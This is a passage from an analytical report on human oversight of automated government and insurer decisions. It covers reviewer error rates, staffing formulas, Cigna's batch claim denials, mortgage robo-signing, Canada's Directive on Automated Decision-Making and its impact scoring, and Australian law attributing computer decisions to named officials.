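| 19,000 (68%) | 8,360 | 10,640 | 900 | 90% |
| 2,800 (10%) | 1,232 | 1,568 | 2,520 | 33% |
| 280 (1%) | 123 | 157 | 2,772 | 4% |

The share of objections that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they oppose. As *p* falls, a larger share of objections is mistaken. With the best software in the table, 96% of objections are wrong. Reviewers who received accurate feedback would then learn to object less often, and they would miss more of the remaining errors.

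The law students' results fit this pattern. The rarest defect in their cases was a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, which appeared in 6 of 204 reviews in each group. Each group caught three of its six. Unaided students rejected about 25 claims on this ground, so about 22 of their objections were mistaken, compared with about 11 for students who had the AI's help. Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into such small numbers, and checking the ownership record also took more reasoning than checking most other requirements.

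Careful checking may also stop being worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer needs 3 minutes to check each of nine lines in a draft, while a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). In a test with planted errors, checking one line caught 32% of them, and checking three caught 48%. The reviewer checked more when told to expect more errors, but it was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

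The same arithmetic applies to a public body, but different people bear the costs. The agency pays for the official's 27 minutes, while the family whose payments stop bears most of the cost of a missed error. An agency that counts only its own costs will stop doing full checks too early.

### Faults in one file and faults in every file

A reviewer has a fair chance of catching an error when something in the file contradicts the recommendation. The software may have misread a date, or a letter from the claimant may explain an absence. The chances improve if the mistake is large, the work is familiar and the evidence is easy to find. Even then, an agency should expect its reviewers to miss a substantial share of errors, since the physicians overlooked at least two-thirds of the planted ones.

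Reading the file more closely may not reveal a systematic error, such as travel data that omits journeys home through Dublin, because the file may contain nothing that contradicts the recommendation. A discriminatory model is even harder to catch, since each of its recommendations can look reasonable on its own.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits to show the limit of having people review only the cases that AI flags. If the AI finds 60% of the payment errors it is capable of detecting, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment accuracy. If it finds all of them, 21 do. The rest still fall short because the AI cannot detect some types of error. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the number to 27. These figures depend on assumed rates, but at any catch rate, reviewers will miss errors that leave no trace in what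 they examine.

Allegheny shows that officials can sometimes catch the effects of a system-wide fault and limit the damage if they have information that the fault does not affect. The faulty queries affected many scores, but the workers also had the caller's account and the original records. A phone call to the woman who flew home through Dublin could provide the same kind of information.

Reviewers can correct the effects of a fault without repairing the system. Workers in Allegheny County saw only a score, not the inputs behind it, and they disregarded many wrong scores without identifying the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the original records.

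## How the number of decisions limits the choice

An agency has to pay for the time its reviewers spend looking for evidence. The number of people it needs follows from a simple formula:

*reviewers = decisions a year × minutes per review ÷ (60 × working hours a year)*

The top line is the total minutes the reviews take, and the bottom line is the minutes one person can work. Suppose each official at the invented agency has 1,500 hours, or 90,000 minutes, a year for reviewing. Approving all 1,000,000 claims would take about 167 reviewers at 15 minutes a claim, or about 11 at one minute. Reviewing only the 28,000 proposed stops at 15 minutes each would take about five reviewers.

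Real agencies can face many more decisions. Spending 15 minutes on each of the roughly 9.9 million tax returns that the Dutch computer decided every year would take 1,650 people. The formula gives a minimum, because claims arrive unevenly and some need a second reviewer.

An auditor who knows how many decisions an agency makes and how many reviewers it employs can also use the formula in reverse to work out the most time a reviewer could have spent on each decision. If the invented agency had 20 reviewers for its 1,000,000 claims, they would have at most 1.8 minutes per claim, whatever the agency's written procedure required.

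### What the extra minutes buy

The table assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the system's 20,000 wrong decisions when they spend 15 minutes on each claim, and 10% when they spend one minute. These rates are illustrative.

| | 15 minutes a claim | 1 minute a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 167 | 11 |
| Hours of review | 250,000 | 16,667 |
| Errors caught | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors left in place | 8,000 | 18,000 |
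| Hours per error caught | 20.8 | 8.3 |

The one-minute review leaves 18,000 of the 20,000 errors in place, but a manager who looked only at the last row would choose it. It takes a fifteenth of the time and catches a sixth as many errors, so each error caught takes less than half as much time. On this measure, the one-minute review looks better as long as it catches more than 4% of errors (60% divided by 15).

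The manager should instead weigh the extra time against the errors it catches. Spending 15 minutes on each decision rather than one takes another 233,333 hours and catches another 10,000 errors, or about 23 hours per error. Most of these errors are wrongly stopped payments, so the agency has to decide whether sparing a family that loss is worth about three days of an official's work.

The table also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. The system gets 980,000 claims right. If the careful reviewers wrongly changed 1% of those, they would create 9,800 new errors while correcting 12,000 of the system's. Reviewing every claim is therefore worthwhile only if reviewers rarely overturn a correct decision.

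### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Software compared the diagnosis on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covered that test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signed the denials in batches. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

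At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 75,000 hours and required about 300 full-time doctors working the invented agency's hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even by spending 250 hours on nothing else, that doctor would have had only about seven seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that the software only matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had the treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Denials make up less than 1% of the company's total claims, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

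These points suggest that the process harms fewer people than the headline figure implies, but they do not show that anyone reviewed the denials. If matching codes settles whether Cigna should pay, a doctor's signature on each denial adds nothing, and the decision that matters is what goes on the list. ProPublica reported that in 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that patients might pay more, and it added the test. Whoever approved that change had far more influence over the denials than the doctors who later signed them.

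The list could also be wrong about a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a Maryland man's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so few such patients would reach an outside review.

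Patients sued Cigna. Their insurance plan required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Neither side had yet proved its case, so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

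The judge also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not challenge it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, and the trial is due in November 2027. The ruling shows how a court might treat a nominal signature, but the patients have not yet proved what Cigna's doctors did.

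### Robo-signing

In 2010 American mortgage companies faced a similar scandal over foreclosures, in which a lender takes a borrower's home to recover an unpaid loan. The companies submitted sworn statements, called affidavits, whose signers claimed to know the facts personally. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a few people sign large numbers of these documents. It lists GMAC Mortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the companies whose employees' testimony raised concerns.

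Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither he nor his team checked that the information in them was accurate. The ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer, Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* put his time at 1.5 minutes per document, based on 10,000 a month. That estimate is high, because it assumes he spent 250 hours a month signing. If he spent 125 hours, he would have had 45 seconds per document.

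Marketplace's *"Robo-signing" comes under scrutiny* (2010) attributed the practice to a flood of paperwork. But GMAC had also chosen how to organise the work. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he led 14 people who printed documents, filled in blanks and sent the finished papers to lawyers. None of the 14 had his authority to sign as a "limited signing officer". If all 15 had signed, each would have had about 11 minutes per document, although GMAC would have needed other staff to prepare the documents.

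More signatures would have helped only if the signatories had checked the facts. Stephan had received three days' training for the role and did nothing in the foreclosure process except sign. In one affidavit, he stated that he had the loan records under his "custody and control", but he could not remember signing it. A Chase employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", so the reliability of her signature depended on checks she had not seen.

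These figures show that the companies could not rely on the signatures to find out how many borrowers wrongly faced foreclosure. The figures don't measure that number either, because an unchecked affidavit can still be accurate. GMAC's parent, Ally Financial, halted foreclosures and evictions in 23 states after the practice became public.

### When output grows faster than review

Stephan and the Cigna doctors may have been extreme cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary organisation as its workload grew. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to double its engineers' output with AI. It measured output by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) each engineer completed. Colleagues normally review such changes before the company accepts them.

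The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the monthly number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
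| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that received written comments still rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21% ÷ 39%), close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company handled the extra work through silent approvals and software.

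The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a common sign that something went wrong, fell slightly. This is evidence that less human review need not quickly lead to more failures. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes.

The results transfer only partly to public bodies. The company was enthusiastic about AI and had no limit on its spending on coding tools, and the study included no comparable company without a productivity target. Developers can also undo a bad software change, often before customers notice, whereas a family whose benefit stops may miss a rent payment before anyone reverses the decision. The study is therefore better evidence of how reviewers respond to a growing workload than of how much harm follows.

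### Whether volume forces the choice

Under the staffing formula, no caseload is too large for individual review if the agency has enough reviewers. At 15 minutes a claim, one reviewer handles 6,000 claims a year, so an agency with 1,000,000 claims and 167 reviewers spends the same time per claim as a small office with 6,000 claims and one reviewer. When an agency says it has too many cases to review, it usually means that it has too few staff for its caseload, often because it expected automation to reduce its spending on salaries.

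The most direct way to review more decisions is to hire more reviewers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed Cigna's system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he called inefficient. His objection is about cost, but a shortage of qualified people is a harder limit, since even a well-funded organization can't hire 300 doctors at short notice.

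An agency can also take longer to decide claims. With 100 reviewers spending 15 minutes on each claim, the hypothetical agency would review 600,000 claims in a year and leave 400,000 waiting. For applicants, that delay could be worse than a moderate error rate. Delay does much less harm when the agency proposes to stop an existing payment, because the person keeps receiving the money while an official checks, though the public bears the cost if the stop was justified.

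Simplifying the rule reduces the time an official needs for each case. An official can confirm an applicant's age much faster than they can judge whether a claimant has really moved abroad. But a simpler rule may ignore circumstances that matter, as happened with the automated Dutch traffic fines.

Finally, an agency can choose not to automate a decision, or not to make it at all. Before Cigna added the nerve test to its list, it paid every claim for that test without review. The change saved an estimated $135 or so per denial, but former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the denials saved money only if nobody reviewed them properly. Cigna could have kept paying the claims, but a public body has less freedom to do so when the law limits who may receive money. It can still choose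 which cases to pursue.

A large number of decisions is a better reason to give up individual review when the system is accurate. If the invented agency's software made only 2,000 errors a year, the same 167 reviewers would catch 1,200 of them, working about 208 hours for each error caught. The agency might prevent more harm by using those hours to find faults in the rules and data. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. For a public body, deciding this openly means having someone approve the system itself.

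## How Canada approves a whole system

Since April 2020, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required Canadian federal departments to assess new automated decision systems before using them on the public. A department scores a system's risks, publishes the result and takes on more duties as the score rises. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government is run.

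The government launched the directive in March 2019 and amended it in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 amendments widened its scope and added measures on explanations, bias testing and peer review.

### Which systems it covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit, is outside it because of the agency's own legislation. If the agency ran an exercise like HMRC's check of travel records, the directive would not require it to assess the system first. National security systems are also outside the directive, but the Government of Canada, in its guide on the directive's scope, asks departments to follow as many requirements as security allows.

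Within the institutions it covers, the directive applies to systems that make decisions alone and to most systems that help with them. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones they have since changed significantly. It also covers pilots whose results affect real people, so a department cannot postpone the assessment by calling its early decisions a trial.

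A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask for an exception. The department's chief information officer and the senior official responsible for the project must approve the request before it goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

### The responsible official

The directive gives most of its duties to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program that uses the system. Assistant deputy ministers are senior civil servants who report to the deputy head, the civil servant in charge of a department. The deputy head can name someone else to take on the duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed requiring that person to be a senior official.

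Under the 2023 text, the assistant deputy minister must arrange bias tests of the data and model, consult lawyers from the concept stage and train staff. The same official is responsible for explaining decisions to the people affected and telling them how to challenge a result. Giving one official duties that might otherwise be spread across lawyers, programmers and managers makes it easier to find the right person to question when something goes wrong.

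The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. The assistant deputy minister runs the program that would use the system, and is responsible for the questionnaire whose score determines whether anyone more senior has to approve the system.

### How the assessment works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A project's raw impact score is the number of points it receives.

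| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it, who is responsible for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
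| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification, data quality |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about how the department is mitigating the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to contest decisions. The tool deducts 15% from the project's raw impact score only if the project earns at least 80% of these points.

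The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate impact), 51% to 75% is Level III (high impact), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high impact).

Because the tool adds up points from six areas, severe harm alone does not put a system at the top level. A project with all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Level IV requires about 129 points, so the project would need another 77 of the 117 available in the other areas. No real project would score zero on everything else, but a simple system that uses little sensitive data could make irreversible decisions and still fall well short of Level IV. Yet the 2023 text describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects.

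The treatment of missing information is also questionable. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing about a danger lowers the score. Suppose a project would score 92 points, or 54%, if its team could answer every question. If the team doesn't know the answers that would add 8 of those points, the score falls to 84, just under 50%, and the project moves from Level III to Level II.

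Departments complete the assessment twice, which should reduce this problem. The team first completes it at the start of the design phase, to learn which requirements to plan for. The team completes it again just before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. By then the team should know more about its data and have test results. The Secretariat also recommends that people from several disciplines complete the questionnaire together, with advice from privacy officials and lawyers.

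The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the scoring among the matters for future reviews, along with whether the requirements for low-impact projects are adequate.

### Publication and peer review

The department must publish the final assessment in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. An applicant, journalist or member of parliament can then see the level and the reasons for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found the timing of publication unclear. The 2023 version of the directive requires publication before the system goes into use, when objections can still prevent harm.

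The 2023 text also requires departments to release government-owned source code, unless it is secret or otherwise protected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed dropping this requirement because the government no longer had to release any other source code. Few benefit claimants would read the code, but an outside expert could use it to check whether the software applies the law correctly, which is much harder to do with only the questionnaire.

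Peer review partly fills this gap. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo it. Under the 2023 text, a department can consult a university researcher, an expert from another public body or a paid contractor, among others. It must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

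A peer reviewer can find systematic errors that an official reviewing one file would miss. But the directive only requires the department to consult the reviewer and publish the findings, so a critical review does not stop the system. It does make it harder for whoever approves the system to claim later that they weren't warned.

### Approval and human involvement by level

The 2023 text combines system-level and decision-level approval at the two upper levels.

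| Requirement in the 2023 text | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human | A human |
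| Approval for the system to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Requiring both forms of approval makes sense where a wrong decision does serious harm, because each can catch mistakes that the other misses. But a deputy head may accept a weak system because officials will check its output, and those officials may trust the output because the deputy head approved the system.

The 2023 text also sets no minimum time or standard for human review. It requires humans to intervene at specific points and make the final decision, but a signature after 1.2 seconds, like those reported at Cigna, might satisfy the wording. Under the stricter 2024 draft, humans at Levels III and IV would have reviewed the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, with the power to override it. At Levels I and II, software could still have decided alone, but humans would have taken part in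 quality assurance and been able to override its decisions.

### How a project can move down a level

Suppose the invented agency is a Canadian department and its benefits system has a raw impact score of 92. That is 54% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level III. The deputy head must approve the system, and officials must make the final decision on each claim. At 15 minutes a claim, this would take about 167 reviewers.

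Now suppose the agency scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%. The tool deducts 15%:

*92 × 0.85 = 78.2, and 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46%*

The system is now at Level II. Under the 2023 text, the agency no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human decision on any claim. It can also replace staff training courses with written documentation. It still needs one peer reviewer and must still test and monitor the system, as the directive generally requires. But the software could stop all 28,000 payments, including the 19,000 it stops wrongly, without an official looking at any of them.

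With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the agency would have received no deduction. So one point on a questionnaire that the agency fills in itself could save it the cost of 167 reviewers. Even an honest team that knows what is at stake may resolve doubtful answers in its own favour, and at Level II the directive would not require the deputy head to approve the result.

The same deduction moves any project with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. It also moves any project with a raw score between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III, where the deputy head rather than the Treasury Board approves the system, and one peer reviewer is enough.

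The deduction can reasonably be defended because it gives departments a reason to improve their data and set up a proper appeals process. Without it, a careful department would face the same requirements as a careless one. The 80% threshold is high, and no project can reduce its score by more than 15%. Losing human review may also matter less than it appears, since reviewers often miss errors. A department might prevent more wrongful stops by spending the money for human review on better data.

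But mitigation points do not measure how many wrong decisions the safeguards prevent. A project can qualify without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. Some measures that earn points, such as an appeals process, help a family only after its payments have stopped. Others protect privacy but do not help a claimant whose travel record is incomplete.

Losing the deputy head's approval is the hardest part to defend. A project can move down a level because its own team claims to have strong safeguards, and it then no longer needs approval from the senior official who could have tested that claim. A sounder rule would use the raw score to determine who approves the system and apply the deduction only to lesser duties such as training. Whether a human must review decisions could then depend on evidence of how often the system is wrong and whether officials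 can catch its mistakes.

The Secretariat's guidance on the tool also states that only a new assessment can change a project's level, and that putting the required safeguards in place does not. A department therefore cannot lower its own level informally after launch, but its mitigation answers in a new assessment could still produce a lower one.

### What changed in 2025

Under the 2023 text, a Level I or II system can operate without anyone's specific approval. The Secretariat's November 2024 draft would have required approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program. Every system would then have had a named approver, although at Levels I and II the approver would also run the program.

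The survey on the draft ran until 8 January 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. In its summary of the amendments, the Secretariat listed stronger "senior-level accountability" among the improvements but did not specify who approves a system at each level. The summary is consistent with the proposed rule on Levels I and II but does not show that the government adopted that rule.

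Other parts of the draft do appear in the current rules. Under the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance, departments must "review, approve and update" their published assessments, whereas the 2023 text required only reviewing and updating. The guidance also cites a second reporting requirement, which has the same number that the draft gave to a new summary of how the system complies with the directive. But the final text does not follow the draft everywhere. In the draft, subsection 6.3.12 dealt with approval for a system to operate, but it now contains the duty to consult lawyers.

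Approving an assessment also commits an official to less than approving a system does, because the official accepts only that the assessment's answers are right, not that the department should use the system despite the risks those answers describe. If the system makes thousands of wrong decisions, an official who approved only the assessment can say that the questionnaire was accurate, while one who approved the system has to explain why the department went ahead. However, the 2023 text does not require the approver to state a tolerated error rate.

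### Operation and reassessment

Once a system is running, the department must monitor its outcomes, keep records of its decisions and publish information on how well it works. The 2024 draft would also have required departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and every human override, and to use these records to correct faults. In Allegheny County, someone required to examine all the overrides together would have been more likely to find the faulty queries.

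The department must also review its assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, handle many cases, or operate in surroundings that change quickly.

Changes that call for a new assessment include applying the system to a different group of people, using it for another service, and passing it to another department for use there. A Canadian department that dropped a check after its pilot, as HMRC did with payroll records, would probably have to reassess the system, because the change could affect who loses money.

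Routine maintenance and security patches do not require a new assessment. Retraining a model on new data requires one only if it significantly affects how the model analyses cases. This condition may be hard to apply to systems that learn patterns from past decisions, because retraining can change which applicants a model marks as risky even when its purpose and design stay the same. The department may not know how large the change is until it has tested the new version.

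### Immigration triage

In 2018, Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. The software identifies straightforward applications and can find those applicants eligible without an officer's assessment. An officer still checks their admissibility, including matters such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. The software cannot refuse anyone, and officers assess the remaining applications in full.

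This arrangement uses both forms of approval in a single application. In a straightforward case, the eligibility finding depends on whoever approved the system, and an officer decides admissibility. Officers make every adverse decision, much as in Norway.

Sorting can disadvantage applicants even when the software does not refuse them. An applicant whose file goes to an officer for a full assessment may wait longer and face questions that others avoid. The UK Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that it only allocated applications. That defence would not exempt a Canadian system from the directive, because the Government of Canada guide expressly includes software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria a machine has defined. The directive does not cover sorting by a clear rule in legislation, such as the applicant's age.

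An officer reviewing one file cannot see unequal treatment across many applications, so the impact assessment is the best place to look for it. The assessment covers how the algorithm uses protected characteristics and how well the system performs for different groups.

Courts usually see only the individual decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision through Chinook. Chinook is a separate tool that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can process them faster. The immigration department says it does not use artificial intelligence or make decisions. The Federal Court judge found that a visa officer had made the decision, although he accepted that software had assembled some of the input. In his view, the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless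 of any part artificial intelligence had played.

In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU Court of Justice looked beyond the formal decision, but it was interpreting a specific restriction on automated decisions. The Canadian judge was applying the general test for reviewing officials' decisions.

An advantage of the Canadian approach is that an officer cannot defend a poor decision by pointing to the software. If the reasons do not support the refusal, the applicant can win without knowing how the software works. But an officer can also give reasonable grounds for refusing an application that received close scrutiny only because the software's sorting was biased. A court that examines only the reasons and the file is unlikely to discover that bias.

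### How binding the directive is

The directive's legal force is uncertain. In *Directive*, Mabkhout uses it as an example of a government instrument that guides officials' discretion but is not truly legally binding. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. This lets the government discipline a department, but it gives a claimant no remedy if the department never completed its assessment.

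Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the Secretariat, which oversees compliance. Participants in the third review wanted open data on whether institutions were following the directive. One of the Secretariat's stated goals for the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister send it a signed report before each system went into use, and that it publish an annual summary of these reports. A signed report would make a false claim of compliance easier to trace to a person, but the Secretariat would still need to check some systems to find out whether the claims were true.

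AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for stricter controls on advanced AI, comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, including continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The questionnaire gives a department points for having safeguards, but a safety case would require it to show why they are sufficient. Preparing one for every Level I system would probably not be worth the effort, but a deputy head deciding whether to approve a Level III system would learn more from a safety case than from a score of 54%.

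## Laws that name a person for a computer's decision

Canada's directive determines who must approve a system, but not whose decision the system's output legally is. Statutes usually give powers to office-holders. If an act says that the secretary of a department may stop a payment, the secretary can delegate that power to officials in particular posts. A program holds no post, so when the invented agency's software stops a payment without an official's approval, the claimant can reasonably ask whether anyone with the power to stop it has used that power.

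### Pintarich's letter

Judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about a similar question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do this to a Deputy Commissioner, and Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

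After phone calls with Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter carried the Deputy Commissioner's name and said the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Accountants Daily quotes a statement that the system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

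Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted his reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had never reached a conclusion on the request. He had wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than $75,000.

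The third judge, Kerr, thought this idea of a decision was becoming outdated, because software now makes complex decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether people generally would understand the result as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, signs it without checking, and cannot later claim to have made no decision.

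Kerr's test better protects people who rely on official letters, since they can't know what the officer was thinking. But it could have cost the public about $318,000 that no official had chosen to give up. Kerr pointed out that the law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as invalid and decide again, but the tax office had not relied on that argument.

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The ruling concerned one tax power, and the majority accepted that their account of what counts as a decision might not fit every legal question. The ruling still creates a risk for agencies whose software decides alone without a statute to support it. If a decision requires a mental process, the invented agency's 28,000 stopped payments might not be decisions, and claimants could argue that the agency had no legal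 basis for withholding the money. The same reasoning could hurt people whose claims the software had granted.

### The Australian drafting model

Parliament can remove this doubt with an attribution rule, which treats a computer's decision as the decision of a named office-holder or body. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Australian government's bills, describes the usual provisions in *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (November 2025). The note is a starting point for agencies that want a bill. It is not a statement of official policy.

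| Question | Usual provision | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Who may arrange for the system? | Someone senior, such as the minister, the secretary of the department or the chief executive | Whether that person can delegate the power, which acts often rule out |
| Who controls it? | Often the same person, though a minister may arrange for a system that the secretary controls | Whether the controller must tell people that a computer decided their case |
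| Whose decision is the output? | The minister's, a senior official's, or that of a body with its own legal personality | Which of them fits the powers the act already gives out |
| Who ensures that decisions are valid? | The person who arranges for the system must take reasonable steps to ensure that a human could validly make the same decisions | What those steps are, which the person should publish |
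| Who can correct a decision? | The person who arranges for the system may substitute their own decision if the computer's is not "the correct or preferable one" | Any time limit, and whether the person must consider requests |

The duty to ensure valid decisions and the power to substitute them cover different mistakes. An official can get a fact wrong without exceeding their legal power, so a system might wrongly stop 19,000 payments because of incomplete travel records without anyone breaching the validity duty. The person who holds the substitution power can correct those decisions, but only if somebody tells them about the mistake. If that person has no duty to consider claimants' requests, the power may go unused.

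Dividing the roles can also separate the power to substitute decisions from knowledge of how the system performs. If the minister arranges for a system and the secretary controls it, the minister has that power, but the secretary's staff see the system's performance. A drafter could give the secretary the power too, or require the secretary to report errors to the minister.

OPC replaced the note in March 2026. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) still requires the act to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for the decision. It omits the earlier note's detail on who arranges for the system, who controls it and who can delegate. Agencies that need legislative authority must instead consult the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct OPC.

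Both versions also allow an act to nominate a body instead of a person, and at least one act in force does so. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited, treats a computer program's decisions as those of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator. A trader who is refused a business name can therefore take the commission to court, but the section does not identify an official who has to explain the refusal. That may be enough for a business name, but when software stops benefits, a named office-holder gives parliament someone to question about the whole system.

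### Australia's unfinished framework

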